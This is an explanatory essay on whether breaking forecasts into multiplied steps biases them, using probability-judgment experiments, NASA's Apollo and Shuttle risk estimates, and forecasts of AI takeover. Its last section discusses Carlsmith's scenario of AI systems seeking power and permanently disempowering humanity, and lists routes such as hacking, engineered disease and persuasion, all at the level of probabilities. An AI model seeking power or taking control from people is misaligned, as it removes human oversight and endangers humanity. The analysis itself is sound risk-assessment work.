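As an invented example, suppose a sudden death was either an accident or natural, and that "accident" has a support of 2 and "natural causes" a support of 8. The judged probability of an accident is 2/10, or 20 per cent. If listing kinds of accident raises the support for "accident" to 3, that probability rises to 3/11, or 27 per cent. If listing kinds of natural death instead raises the support for "natural causes" to 12, the judged probability of an accident falls to 2/14, or 14 per cent. Tversky and Koehler report that their experiments confirmed both effects, with an event's judged probability rising when the event was broken into parts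 and falling when the alternative was.

The second effect is the closest thing in this research to the downward bias that Yudkowsky alleges. If a disaster needs five steps, it can be avoided in five ways, because any of the steps might fail. Someone who asks how each step could fail is breaking up the alternative to the disaster, so by this theory her estimate for the disaster should fall. Kaufman did this in his cryonics estimate when he listed 31 ways for the plan to fail but made no comparable list of ways for scientists to recover a person from a frozen brain. A supporter of cryonics could instead have listed every method that might recover the person, asked how likely it was that all of them would fail, and probably reached a much higher estimate of success.

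That application of the theory is an inference, though. Kaufman was also multiplying conditional probabilities, whereas people in these experiments give a judgment without multiplying anything. Breaking up a description also doesn't always have the effect that the theory predicts. The formula requires the judged probabilities of an event and its alternative to add up to 100 per cent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the sum can be below 100 per cent as well as above it, and proposed an extension of the theory to allow for this.

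Tversky and Koehler also found that the estimates for the parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. So Gigerenzer seems to be right that frequencies help, though here they reduced the inconsistency without removing it. Forecasts of unprecedented disasters are nearly always stated as probabilities, where the inconsistency is larger.

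### Other endings to the Cuban missile crisis

Experts on world politics made the same kind of error about the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the crisis ended peacefully. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked the experts how likely other endings had been. Some judged the more violent endings as a single group. Others judged each kind of violent ending separately, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it. Judging the kinds separately raised the total probability that the experts gave to violence.

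Tetlock and Lebow saw some benefit in having experts imagine particular alternatives to what happened. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory of world politics, and who preferred a settled explanation, tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way, and the exercise could loosen that conviction. But the more effort experts put into alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes, including the real one, have to add up to 100 per cent, and an expert who finds each new scenario plausible can easily exceed that total.

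Nobody knows the true chance of war in 1962, so the higher estimates may have been closer to it. People who know how a crisis ended tend to see that ending as inevitable, and listing the alternatives may have corrected for this. The experiment is better evidence about how a list changes an estimate than about whether people should make lists. It also supports TFD's complaint about long lists of overestimated routes, since even specialists did not lower the probability of each route enough when they listed more of them.

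### Does multiplying steps make forecasts too low?

None of these experiments tests Yudkowsky's claim directly. To do that, researchers would ask one group of forecasters for the probability of each event in a set, and a second group for the conditional probability of each step leading to it. They would multiply the second group's answers for each event and compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. They would need many events, because out of 100, only about six would happen if each had a true probability of 6 per cent, and about two if each had a true probability of 2 per cent.

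There is very little evidence of this kind. The case for a downward bias rests mainly on examples such as Silver's forecast and on reasons to expect such a bias. As of late 2026, there also appears to be no good test with AI forecasters, although they would be well suited to one. A language model could answer both versions of a thousand questions in separate sessions, with no memory of the other version.

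The chance of an underestimate somewhere in a long chain is a weak reason to think the product is too low, because overestimates at other stages can offset it. If a forecaster says 0.5 for a stage that should have been 0.6, and 0.6 for one that should have been 0.5, the two errors cancel when she multiplies. The argument that an underestimate is almost certain also relies on multiplying guessed probabilities. For example, it might assume that she has a 90 per cent chance of not underestimating the first of six stages, and 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 per cent for the rest, which gives her only an 8 per cent chance of underestimating none of them.

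A better reason applies when the forecaster is arguing with someone. Suppose a sceptic doubts all five steps of another person's prediction, and the first three then happen. He has learned that the other person understands the subject better than he does, which should raise his estimate for the last two steps. He can't easily allow for this in advance, because he would have to imagine trusting a view of the world that he currently finds unconvincing.

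However, when multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a lower figure than someone's overall impression, the impression may have been too high. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios favours outcomes that require a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A plan with seven steps, each 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, will succeed 48 per cent of the time. Most people would expect better, so multiplying here makes their estimate lower and more accurate.

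The experiments suggest that listing the steps an event needs, and asking how each might fail, tends to lower an estimate of its probability, while listing the routes to the event tends to raise it. The evidence for routes is much stronger. The effect of listing steps also depends on judging them one by one, since forecasters who read two steps as a single story gave it a higher probability than the outcome alone. Whether raising or lowering the estimate makes it more accurate depends on whether it would have been too low or too high without the list.

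Long lists can lead a cautious person to opposite conclusions about the same event. If she lists 100 necessary steps and never gives a step more than a 99 per cent chance, she will give the event at most a 37 per cent chance. If she lists 100 independent routes to the event and never gives a route less than a 1 per cent chance, she will give it at least a 63 per cent chance.

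## Apollo and the Space Shuttle: calculated odds and flight records

Calculated odds for NASA's missions have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In the 1960s a contractor reportedly calculated that a successful Moon landing was very unlikely, but Apollo landed on six of its seven attempts. In the 1980s NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, but the agency lost two in 135 flights. Spacecraft are easier to study than nominations or cryonics, because engineers can test the parts and a fleet may fly often enough to provide some check on the overall estimate.

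### The Apollo estimate

The earliest good source for the Apollo figure appears to be *The Challenger Disaster*, a 1989 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It relies on Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer during Apollo, who said that General Electric's office in Daytona Beach, Florida, had done a full numerical risk assessment of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. The chance of success came out at "less than 5 percent". According to Cohen, NASA's administrator thought the numbers could do irreparable harm if they became public, and ended the work.

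The 5 per cent is safest treated as one senior engineer's recollection. Cohen was well placed to know, but he was speaking more than twenty years later, and the article gives no date, method or inputs for the study. Other sources support only parts of the story. NASA's risk assessment guide for its own managers introduces it with "Legend has it". *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the lunar spacecraft, confirms that the agency hired General Electric for reliability studies. Miller, in *Reliability Engineering at GE Apollo Support Department*, recalls working at the Daytona Beach office from 1964 to 1966, but doesn't mention the estimate.

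Better-documented figures from the same period are much higher. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) lists the target probability that each of the vehicle's six main parts would do its job.

| Part of the vehicle | NASA's target | Target based on the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.95 | 0.9071 |
| Second stage | 0.95 | 0.9155 |
| Third stage | 0.95 | 0.9414 |
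| Instrument unit | 0.99 | 0.992 |
| Command and service module | 0.96 | 0.9638 |
| Lunar module | 0.98 | 0.987 |
| All six multiplied | 0.80 | 0.74 |

NASA's goal for the whole mission was a reliability of 0.90, but its targets for the parts combined to less than that. The goals in the contracts combined to even less, mostly because of the engines. If every engine had a reliability of 0.999, the first stage would reach 0.95, but the goals in the engine contracts lowered it to about 0.91.

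NASA also calculated a 0.96 chance that the crew would survive. By these figures, about 27 per cent of missions would fail, but the astronauts would survive roughly six in seven of those failures.

These numbers are targets, so they can't be used to judge whether General Electric's figure was reasonable. NASA was still analysing preliminary predictions of how reliable most of the equipment would be, and the targets don't meaningfully account for the crew, the launch site or the ground support. But multiplying them gives about a three in four chance that a mission would succeed, which shows how much the answer depends on the inputs.

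### How the product could come out so low

Small differences in the inputs can produce a gap that large. Suppose a mission needs all of its 1,000 parts to work, and each independently fails 3 times in 10,000. The chance of success is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. An analyst who has little data and cautiously assumes 3 failures in 1,000 gets 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. Both failure rates might look tiny to her, and she would need a lot of testing to tell them apart.

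NASA came to believe that standard failure rates were too pessimistic. A 1985 safety analysis from its Johnson Space Center, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, attributes this to the stricter requirements that contractors for crewed flights had to meet. This argument may well have been right about Apollo, but when NASA used a similar one about the Shuttle's boosters, it turned out to be badly wrong.

A simple product also counts every failure as the end of the mission, even one the crew can repair. On Apollo 11, the switch broke off a circuit breaker needed for the engine that would lift the astronauts off the Moon, and Buzz Aldrin pushed the breaker in with a felt-tip pen. An analyst who listed the breaker as essential and did not allow for repairs would have counted that mission as lost.

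Backups also affect the odds, though some save only the crew and not the mission. Lambright (1998), in *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management*, describes how NASA planned Apollo 8, the first crewed flight to the Moon. The spacecraft needed its main engine to leave lunar orbit. Earlier safety reviews had counted the lunar module as a possible lifeboat, because its engine could push the spacecraft home if the main one failed. If the main engine failed on 1 flight in 100 and the module could take over in 9 cases out of 10, the chance of stranding the crew would be 1 in 1,000. But the lunar module was behind schedule and Apollo 8 flew without one, so its chance would have been 1 in 100. On Apollo 13 the module served as a lifeboat and saved the crew, but the mission did not land on the Moon, so this kind of backup would not have raised the probability that General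 Electric reportedly calculated.

The hardware also improved as NASA's engineers spent years finding and fixing faults, particularly after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967. An early calculation could therefore have been right about the hardware of its day and still have been a poor forecast for the hardware that later flew.

The landings are strong evidence against the estimate if it meant that each mission had an independent 5 per cent chance of success. At those odds, the chance of at least six successes in seven attempts is about one in ten million, compared with 40 per cent if each mission had a 73 per cent chance. But the landings are much weaker evidence if the 5 per cent expressed doubt about the whole design, so that either nearly every mission would succeed or nearly none would. The chance of at least six successes would then have been close to 5 per cent.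 This is the same distinction as in the example of the strong or weak candidate. Cohen doesn't say which kind of 5 per cent it was.

Boyer (2018), in a NASA presentation, confirms that the agency abandoned numerical risk assessment because the Apollo risk looked too high, and did not return to it until after the Challenger accident. Instead, NASA listed the ways each component could fail and ranked the worst by their consequences, without including how likely each failure was. A "Criticality 1" failure, for example, could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle. Will Willoughby, who had run reliability and safety for Apollo, defended this approach to IEEE Spectrum, saying that tests give only a snapshot under particular conditions. He had a point, but NASA also stopped collecting much of the data that a better estimate would have needed. For example, it did not record how long Shuttle components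 had run, partly because of the cost and the bookkeeping.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burnt through two rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

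IEEE Spectrum traces the managers' number to a series of safety studies for Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe that NASA planned to launch from a Shuttle. The number did not come from multiplying a long list of measured failure rates. The first study found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the study assumed 1 in 1,000 for each Shuttle booster, then added a second option of 1 in 10,000, because the boosters had improved. A 1983 study for the Air Force found no quantitative justification for these figures and suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's 1985 analysis nevertheless gave 1 in 100,000 for a fracture in a booster's case or joints, a failure similar to the one that destroyed Challenger.

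Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that he still believed the figure of 1 in 100,000, and called it "our design objective". NASA had labelled its Apollo targets as targets in 1965, but here it was using a target as an estimate. Multiplying such targets together will give a tiny probability even if the arithmetic is correct.

Engineers did not all agree with one another either. For the Shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, Feynman collected these estimates of the chance of failure:

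- NASA management: 1 in 100,000
- Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer: 1 in 10,000
- Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre: 1 in 300
- An independent engineer: 1 or 2 in 100

Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half, because engineers had fixed many of the early faults. He guessed that at least one new surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implied a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The Shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he took 1 in 500 as the minimum for the whole flight, before adding the known but unsolved problems. If he had used the three failures in the second half, he would have got 1 in 83 per engine. His estimate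 is rough, but a reader can see where each number comes from and change it.

The Shuttle fleet made 135 flights. NASA lost Columbia in 2003 as well as Challenger, so the rate of loss was 1 in 68. If the risk on every flight had been the managers' 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been 39 per cent. The Shuttle's record favours the engineers' figure over the managers' by a factor of more than 250,000, whereas Trump's nomination favoured a 12 per cent forecast over a 2 per cent one by a factor of only six.

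The engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights, though. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's later risk model and thirty years of flight experience to work out what the risk had been at different times. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mainly after NASA had learned from the two accidents what to fix, and ended up almost ten times lower. According to the space news site collectSPACE, NASA's retrospective study put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last.

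Those odds imply an average of 2.6 losses in 25 flights, but there was only one. The chance of one loss or none would have been about one in four, so the record is compatible with NASA's new figures but does little to confirm them. The people who made the later estimates also knew which parts had failed. Still, if the figures are roughly right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of ten, and the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of ten thousand.

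### What it takes to show that a failure rate is tiny

Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. To see how much that proves, suppose that each flight has the same probability p of a loss and that the flights are independent. The chance of n flights with no losses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before such a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. That means solving

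(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per flight is approximately 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 24 flights the formula gives 12.5 per cent, and the exact bound is 11.7 per cent, so the clean record could not rule out the 1 in 9 risk that NASA later calculated. To show by experience alone that the risk was no more than 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 clean flights, which would take 820 years at one launch a day.

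The 3/n rule gives only an upper limit, so the risk could still have been below 12 per cent after 24 successes. Engineers can also learn from near-failures, which Feynman pointed out should show up fairly soon if the risk is not really tiny. They had shown up on earlier Shuttle flights, when hot gas eroded O-rings. On one flight the erosion went only a third as deep as it would have needed to for the ring to fail, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Engineers design a beam not to crack at all, so any crack means that they have misunderstood something. In the same way, the O-ring erosion was evidence of a problem, even on flights that NASA counted as evidence of safety.

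Software can require even more testing. In 1993 two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered the requirement that a life-critical system fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years. If the testers corrected a fault, they would have a new program, which might contain a new fault.

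Butler and Finelli also looked at two ways around the problem. One is to track how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and extrapolate. But reaching a rate of one failure in a billion hours means extrapolating far beyond anything the testers have observed. The other is to write several versions of the program and have them vote, so that a wrong answer gets through only if a majority fail. Multiplying modest failure rates can then produce a tiny one, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that checking this would take about as much testing as measuring the tiny failure rate directly.

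### Parts that fail together

Challenger's joint had a second O-ring in case the first failed, but hot gas burnt through both. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one cause disables several parts that are meant to back each other up. The commission found that earlier O-ring damage was linked to cold weather, and Challenger took off at a record low temperature.

An invented example shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose each of two seals fails on 1 launch in 300. If they are independent, both fail on 1 launch in 90,000, which is close to the managers' figure. Now suppose the seals fail only on cold mornings, when 1 launch in 100 takes place, and each then has an independent 1 in 3 chance of failing. Each seal still fails on 1 launch in 300, but both fail on 1 launch in 900 (1/100 × 1/3 × 1/3). Someone deciding whether to launch on a cold morning faces a 1 in 9 chance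 that both will fail.

Parts can fail together without being next to each other. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a set of slides, gives the example of two valves on separate lines. If they have a similar design and manufacturer and do the same work in the same conditions, they will fail together more often than you would expect from their individual failure rates. The Shuttle's four main computers compared results so that a majority could remove a faulty one, which was good protection against a broken computer. But as Feynman described, all four used the same algorithm, so a mistake in it could give four identical wrong answers that the vote would not catch. The Shuttle also carried a fifth, independent computer that could control the descent.

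John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether writing separate programs solves this problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million randomly generated inputs.

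Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 130 times. That happened 1,255 times, almost ten times as often, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and people who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same ones. The programmers were students writing a fairly small program, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. A second version may still help, but the experiment shows that having different people write each version is not enough to justify multiplying the failure rates.

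Engineers can still get a believable low probability by multiplying if they model the shared causes. One method is to estimate what fraction of a part's failures will also disable its backup. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 uses, and 10 per cent of those failures also disable the second valve. The chance of losing both from a shared cause is 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Separate failures of the two valves add less than one in a million. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000 would have given a total of one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. Almost all of the risk depends on the 10 per cent estimate, so a critic should question that first.

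A low product is trustworthy when the failure rates come from tests of the actual parts in the conditions they will face, when someone has checked how often the parts fail together, and when the calculation includes causes that could disable several at once. A mistake in the reasoning could still make the answer wrong, however good the measurements. But critics of such a calculation can dispute a specific figure, such as the 10 per cent for the valves. NASA could support its figure of 1 in 100,000 only with engineering judgment, and many of its own engineers disagreed with it.

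## Takeover by AI: the same steps multiplied to different answers

NASA's engineers could test valves and count flights, but nobody can do the equivalent for an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Anyone who splits a takeover into steps therefore has to guess every probability. Carlsmith (2021) did this in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. The foundation then asked other people to assign their own probabilities to his steps. When each person's probabilities were multiplied, the overall estimates ranged from about one in five million to more than three in four.

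### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. These systems would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

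His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
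5. They go on to take power permanently from nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip a premise, for example because someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He didn't trust the figure much. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and he got about 1 per cent when he used low values for every premise and about 40 per cent when he used high ones.

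He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and discussed all three faults Yudkowsky had found in Silver's forecast. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also tried versions that estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence, because he was already used to the six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. But he made the good point, in defence of long lists, that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen.

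The 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, without publishing a new figure for each premise. Raising only the first two premises to certainty would bring the product to 9.9 per cent. By late 2026 AI companies were selling systems that plan and carry out long tasks, so his 80 per cent for the premise about incentives looks low.

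In October 2023, after a group of experienced forecasters had given much lower answers, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat toward them, but not far. He has since said that his report paid too little attention to how an AI would weigh what it could gain or lose by seeking power. An AI with troublesome goals might still decide that a takeover attempt wasn't worth the risk, which would lower the probability of the fourth premise in particular.

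### The reviewers' numbers

Twelve people, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, published reviews. The highest estimate came from Nate Soares, who was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put the risk at 77 per cent using Carlsmith's three-premise version and 69 per cent using all six premises, and thought both figures were too low. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about the same premises.

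| Premise | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 75% | 80% | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 0.1% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 95% | 95% |
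| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| **All six multiplied** | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 5% | 44% | 69% |
| **Overall answer** | 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 65% | over 77% |

The philosopher David Thorstad's answer is low mainly because of two premises. He gave the third a probability of 0.1 per cent and the fifth 0.5 per cent, which multiply to 1 in 200,000. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 per cent for both, his final estimate would have been 0.7 per cent. As with Kaufman's questions about cryonics, the separate numbers show where the two men disagree.

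Surprisingly, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises, where their medians multiply to 42 per cent, compared with his 21 per cent. But they gave the last three a combined probability of only 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent. So they thought it fairly likely that dangerous AI systems would be easier to build than safe ones, but almost certain that people would stay in control of them.

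Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their overall answer. The median for each question can come from a different person, so the gap doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected powerful AI much sooner than most of the reviewers, also gave an overall answer above the product of his steps, 65 per cent against 44. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and the reviewers could give an overall figure that did not match their steps.

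The superforecasters also answered a two-step version of the question. They gave a 40 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive by 2070, and a 6 per cent chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those figures multiply to 2.4 per cent, more than double their answer to Carlsmith's question. Some of the difference must come from the extra 130 years, so this isn't a clean test of whether fewer steps produce higher answers.

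### Reviewers who disagree about everything at once

Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others. A 2023 analysis of their answers found a positive correlation in 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If the pairs were independent and positive and negative correlations were equally likely, 13 or more pairs would be positively correlated about 0.4 per cent of the time.

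The 15 pairs aren't independent, though, because their correlations all come from the same six columns of numbers. The analysis covered only 11 reviewers and required some guesswork, since Soares's entry in the table of reviews combined several premises into one. Its author warned readers to put almost no trust in the calculation and asked whether it would have appeared if the result had been the opposite.

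Even a solid correlation would show only that the same people tend to be pessimistic about several premises, not that any of them had misjudged the probability of a premise given the earlier ones. A reviewer who thinks companies give in to commercial pressure will reasonably expect both strong incentives to build dangerous systems and careless use of them.

The correlation does matter to a reader combining the reviews. Ten reviewers gave figures for all six premises, counting Soares's quick estimates. A reader who gives each of the ten an equal chance of being right should average their ten products, which gives 17 per cent. If she instead averages the ten answers to each premise and then multiplies the averages, she gets 7.6 per cent. Averaging first is the same mistake as multiplying even chances for a candidate who may be strong or weak. As the early premises come true, she should give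 more weight to the reviewers who expected them to. The 17 per cent is hardly a consensus, however, because two-thirds of it comes from Soares and Kokotajlo.

### Soares's objection

Soares argued that Carlsmith's format had largely determined his answer, because if each of n steps is given a probability near 50 per cent, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent is between them.

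But if the number of steps largely determined the answer, Carlsmith's three-premise version should have given a much higher answer than his six-premise one, and it didn't. That check is weak for the reason already given. Soares tried the same check on himself, guessing that six premises would give him a lower answer than three, and they did, by eight points. He knew what he was testing, so this isn't strong evidence either. The difference is also much smaller than the gap between his answer and Carlsmith's.

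The three-premise version shows where most of that gap comes from. Soares put the chance that powerful AI would arrive at 85 per cent, against Carlsmith's 65, which makes Soares's answer 1.3 times as high. He put the chance that safe versions would be difficult to build at 95 per cent, against Carlsmith's 35, for another factor of 2.7. For the final step, from unsafe systems in use to catastrophe, he gave 95 per cent against Carlsmith's 20, a factor of nearly five. These are large disagreements about AI, and they would remain even if neither man multiplied probabilities.

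Carlsmith and Soares disagreed, for example, about whether people would respond to a serious accident. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise only 40 per cent, partly because he thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, might lead people to get the problem under control. Soares doubted that such a warning would often come, because he thought few AI systems would be capable of doing that much damage but not of killing everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. Covid had cost about $10 trillion, he said, and governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

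Carlsmith found the Covid comparison fairly compelling, but he pointed out that people had also reacted to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war. Still, he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be able to take over completely. Doubling that figure to 80 per cent would have doubled his total to about 10 per cent. Soares's objection was most useful here, because it identified a particular conditional probability that might be too low and gave a reason.

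They also discussed what might link all the premises. Carlsmith suggested a very rapid rise in AI abilities, generally incompetent responses by governments and companies, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI. He saw no obvious reason why when powerful AI arrives should affect how hard it is to control. But if Yudkowsky made one correct prediction, that would still be a reason to trust his next one more.

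### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) has a longer list. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with a strong record in forecasting competitions, wrote it for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" because it is harder to achieve than AI that is merely as clever as a person.

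| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
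| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten multiplied** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a method like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they argued that it was fair in this case, because they had chosen steps that nearly any path to transformative AGI would need and had conditioned each one on the steps before it. Conditioning raised some of their figures. For example, they expected a world with working AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's world does.

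Other figures were lower, on the reasoning that AGI would make war and regulation more likely. A country might attack if it expected a rival's AGI to destroy its economy and military power, and governments would be more likely to regulate once people felt that their jobs were unsafe. These are reasonable examples of how conditioning on early successes can make later steps less likely.

But their calculation handles timing awkwardly. The last five steps multiply to 38 per cent, so even if engineers solved every technical problem, something would still stop the project 62 per cent of the time. Whether that is plausible depends on when they solve them. If the project is finished in 2033, a war in 2040 can't derail it. If AI research goes quickly, the algorithms arrive early, the factories have more years to expand and there is less time for a disaster to intervene. The speed of progress therefore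 affects the chances of nearly all ten steps, as a candidate's strength affects the chances at each stage of a nomination. The two authors considered how each step depends on earlier successes, but a single figure for each step doesn't distinguish an early success from one just before the deadline.

They also thought that reaching 10 per cent would require unreasonably high probabilities. The steps would have to average about 79 per cent, compared with their own average of 58 per cent. Someone who expects fast progress would not find 79 per cent unreasonable.

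By late 2026 none of the ten steps was complete. AI systems had become much better at programming, mathematics and long tasks than they were in 2023, which is a reason to raise the first two probabilities. But nobody had a system that could do nearly all human work for what human workers cost. War, disease and economic depression had not stopped AI development, but those steps cover the period to 2043, so a few years without such a disruption are only weak evidence about them.

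The list still helps us work out how much this progress matters. If we treat both software steps as certain and change nothing else, the total rises from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. That would contradict the essay's title, but it would not make transformative AGI by 2043 likely. If we treat the cost step as certain too, the total rises to 10 per cent. The 16 per cent for cost therefore most needs checking. The authors based it on estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and that hardware would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. They were very unsure how much computing an AGI would need relative to a brain, and a reader who expects it to need much less has reason to raise the 16 per cent.

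The 0.4 per cent is not an estimate of the risk of takeover. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside scenarios in which an AI does something catastrophic once, for example by designing a virus, because such an act wouldn't require low running costs or robots. Carlsmith's first premise is less demanding and has a later deadline, so his 65 per cent doesn't contradict their figure.

### Adding up routes to takeover

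Soares also thinks there are more routes to disaster than Carlsmith's list allows. When Carlsmith asked which routes his premises missed, Soares was mostly thinking of someone unintentionally releasing a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to use. He also expected some surprising exception to one of the premises. The EA Forum uses Carlsmith's report as its example of a conjunctive model and a 2022 essay by Soares as its example of a disjunctive one.

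Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his estimate would rise from 5 per cent to 10, still far below Soares's 77.

Another kind of list gives the ways an AI might defeat humanity once it tried, such as hacking, engineered diseases, molecular machines or persuasion. These all belong in the fifth premise, so adding more of them can raise the total only to a limited extent. Carlsmith's first four premises multiply to 13.5 per cent. Even if an AI had so many ways to win that the last two premises were certain, his total could not exceed 13.5 per cent plus whatever he added for cases that skip a premise. To reach Soares's figure, a forecaster has to believe that dangerous systems are much more likely to exist and seek power.

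An invented example shows how a shared requirement affects the total. Suppose there are five routes to takeover, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. Now suppose that every route requires an AI that is both willing and able to attempt a takeover. There is a 20 per cent chance of such an AI, and if it exists, each route independently has a 50 per cent chance of success. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 19 per cent. Adding more routes could not raise it above 20 per cent.

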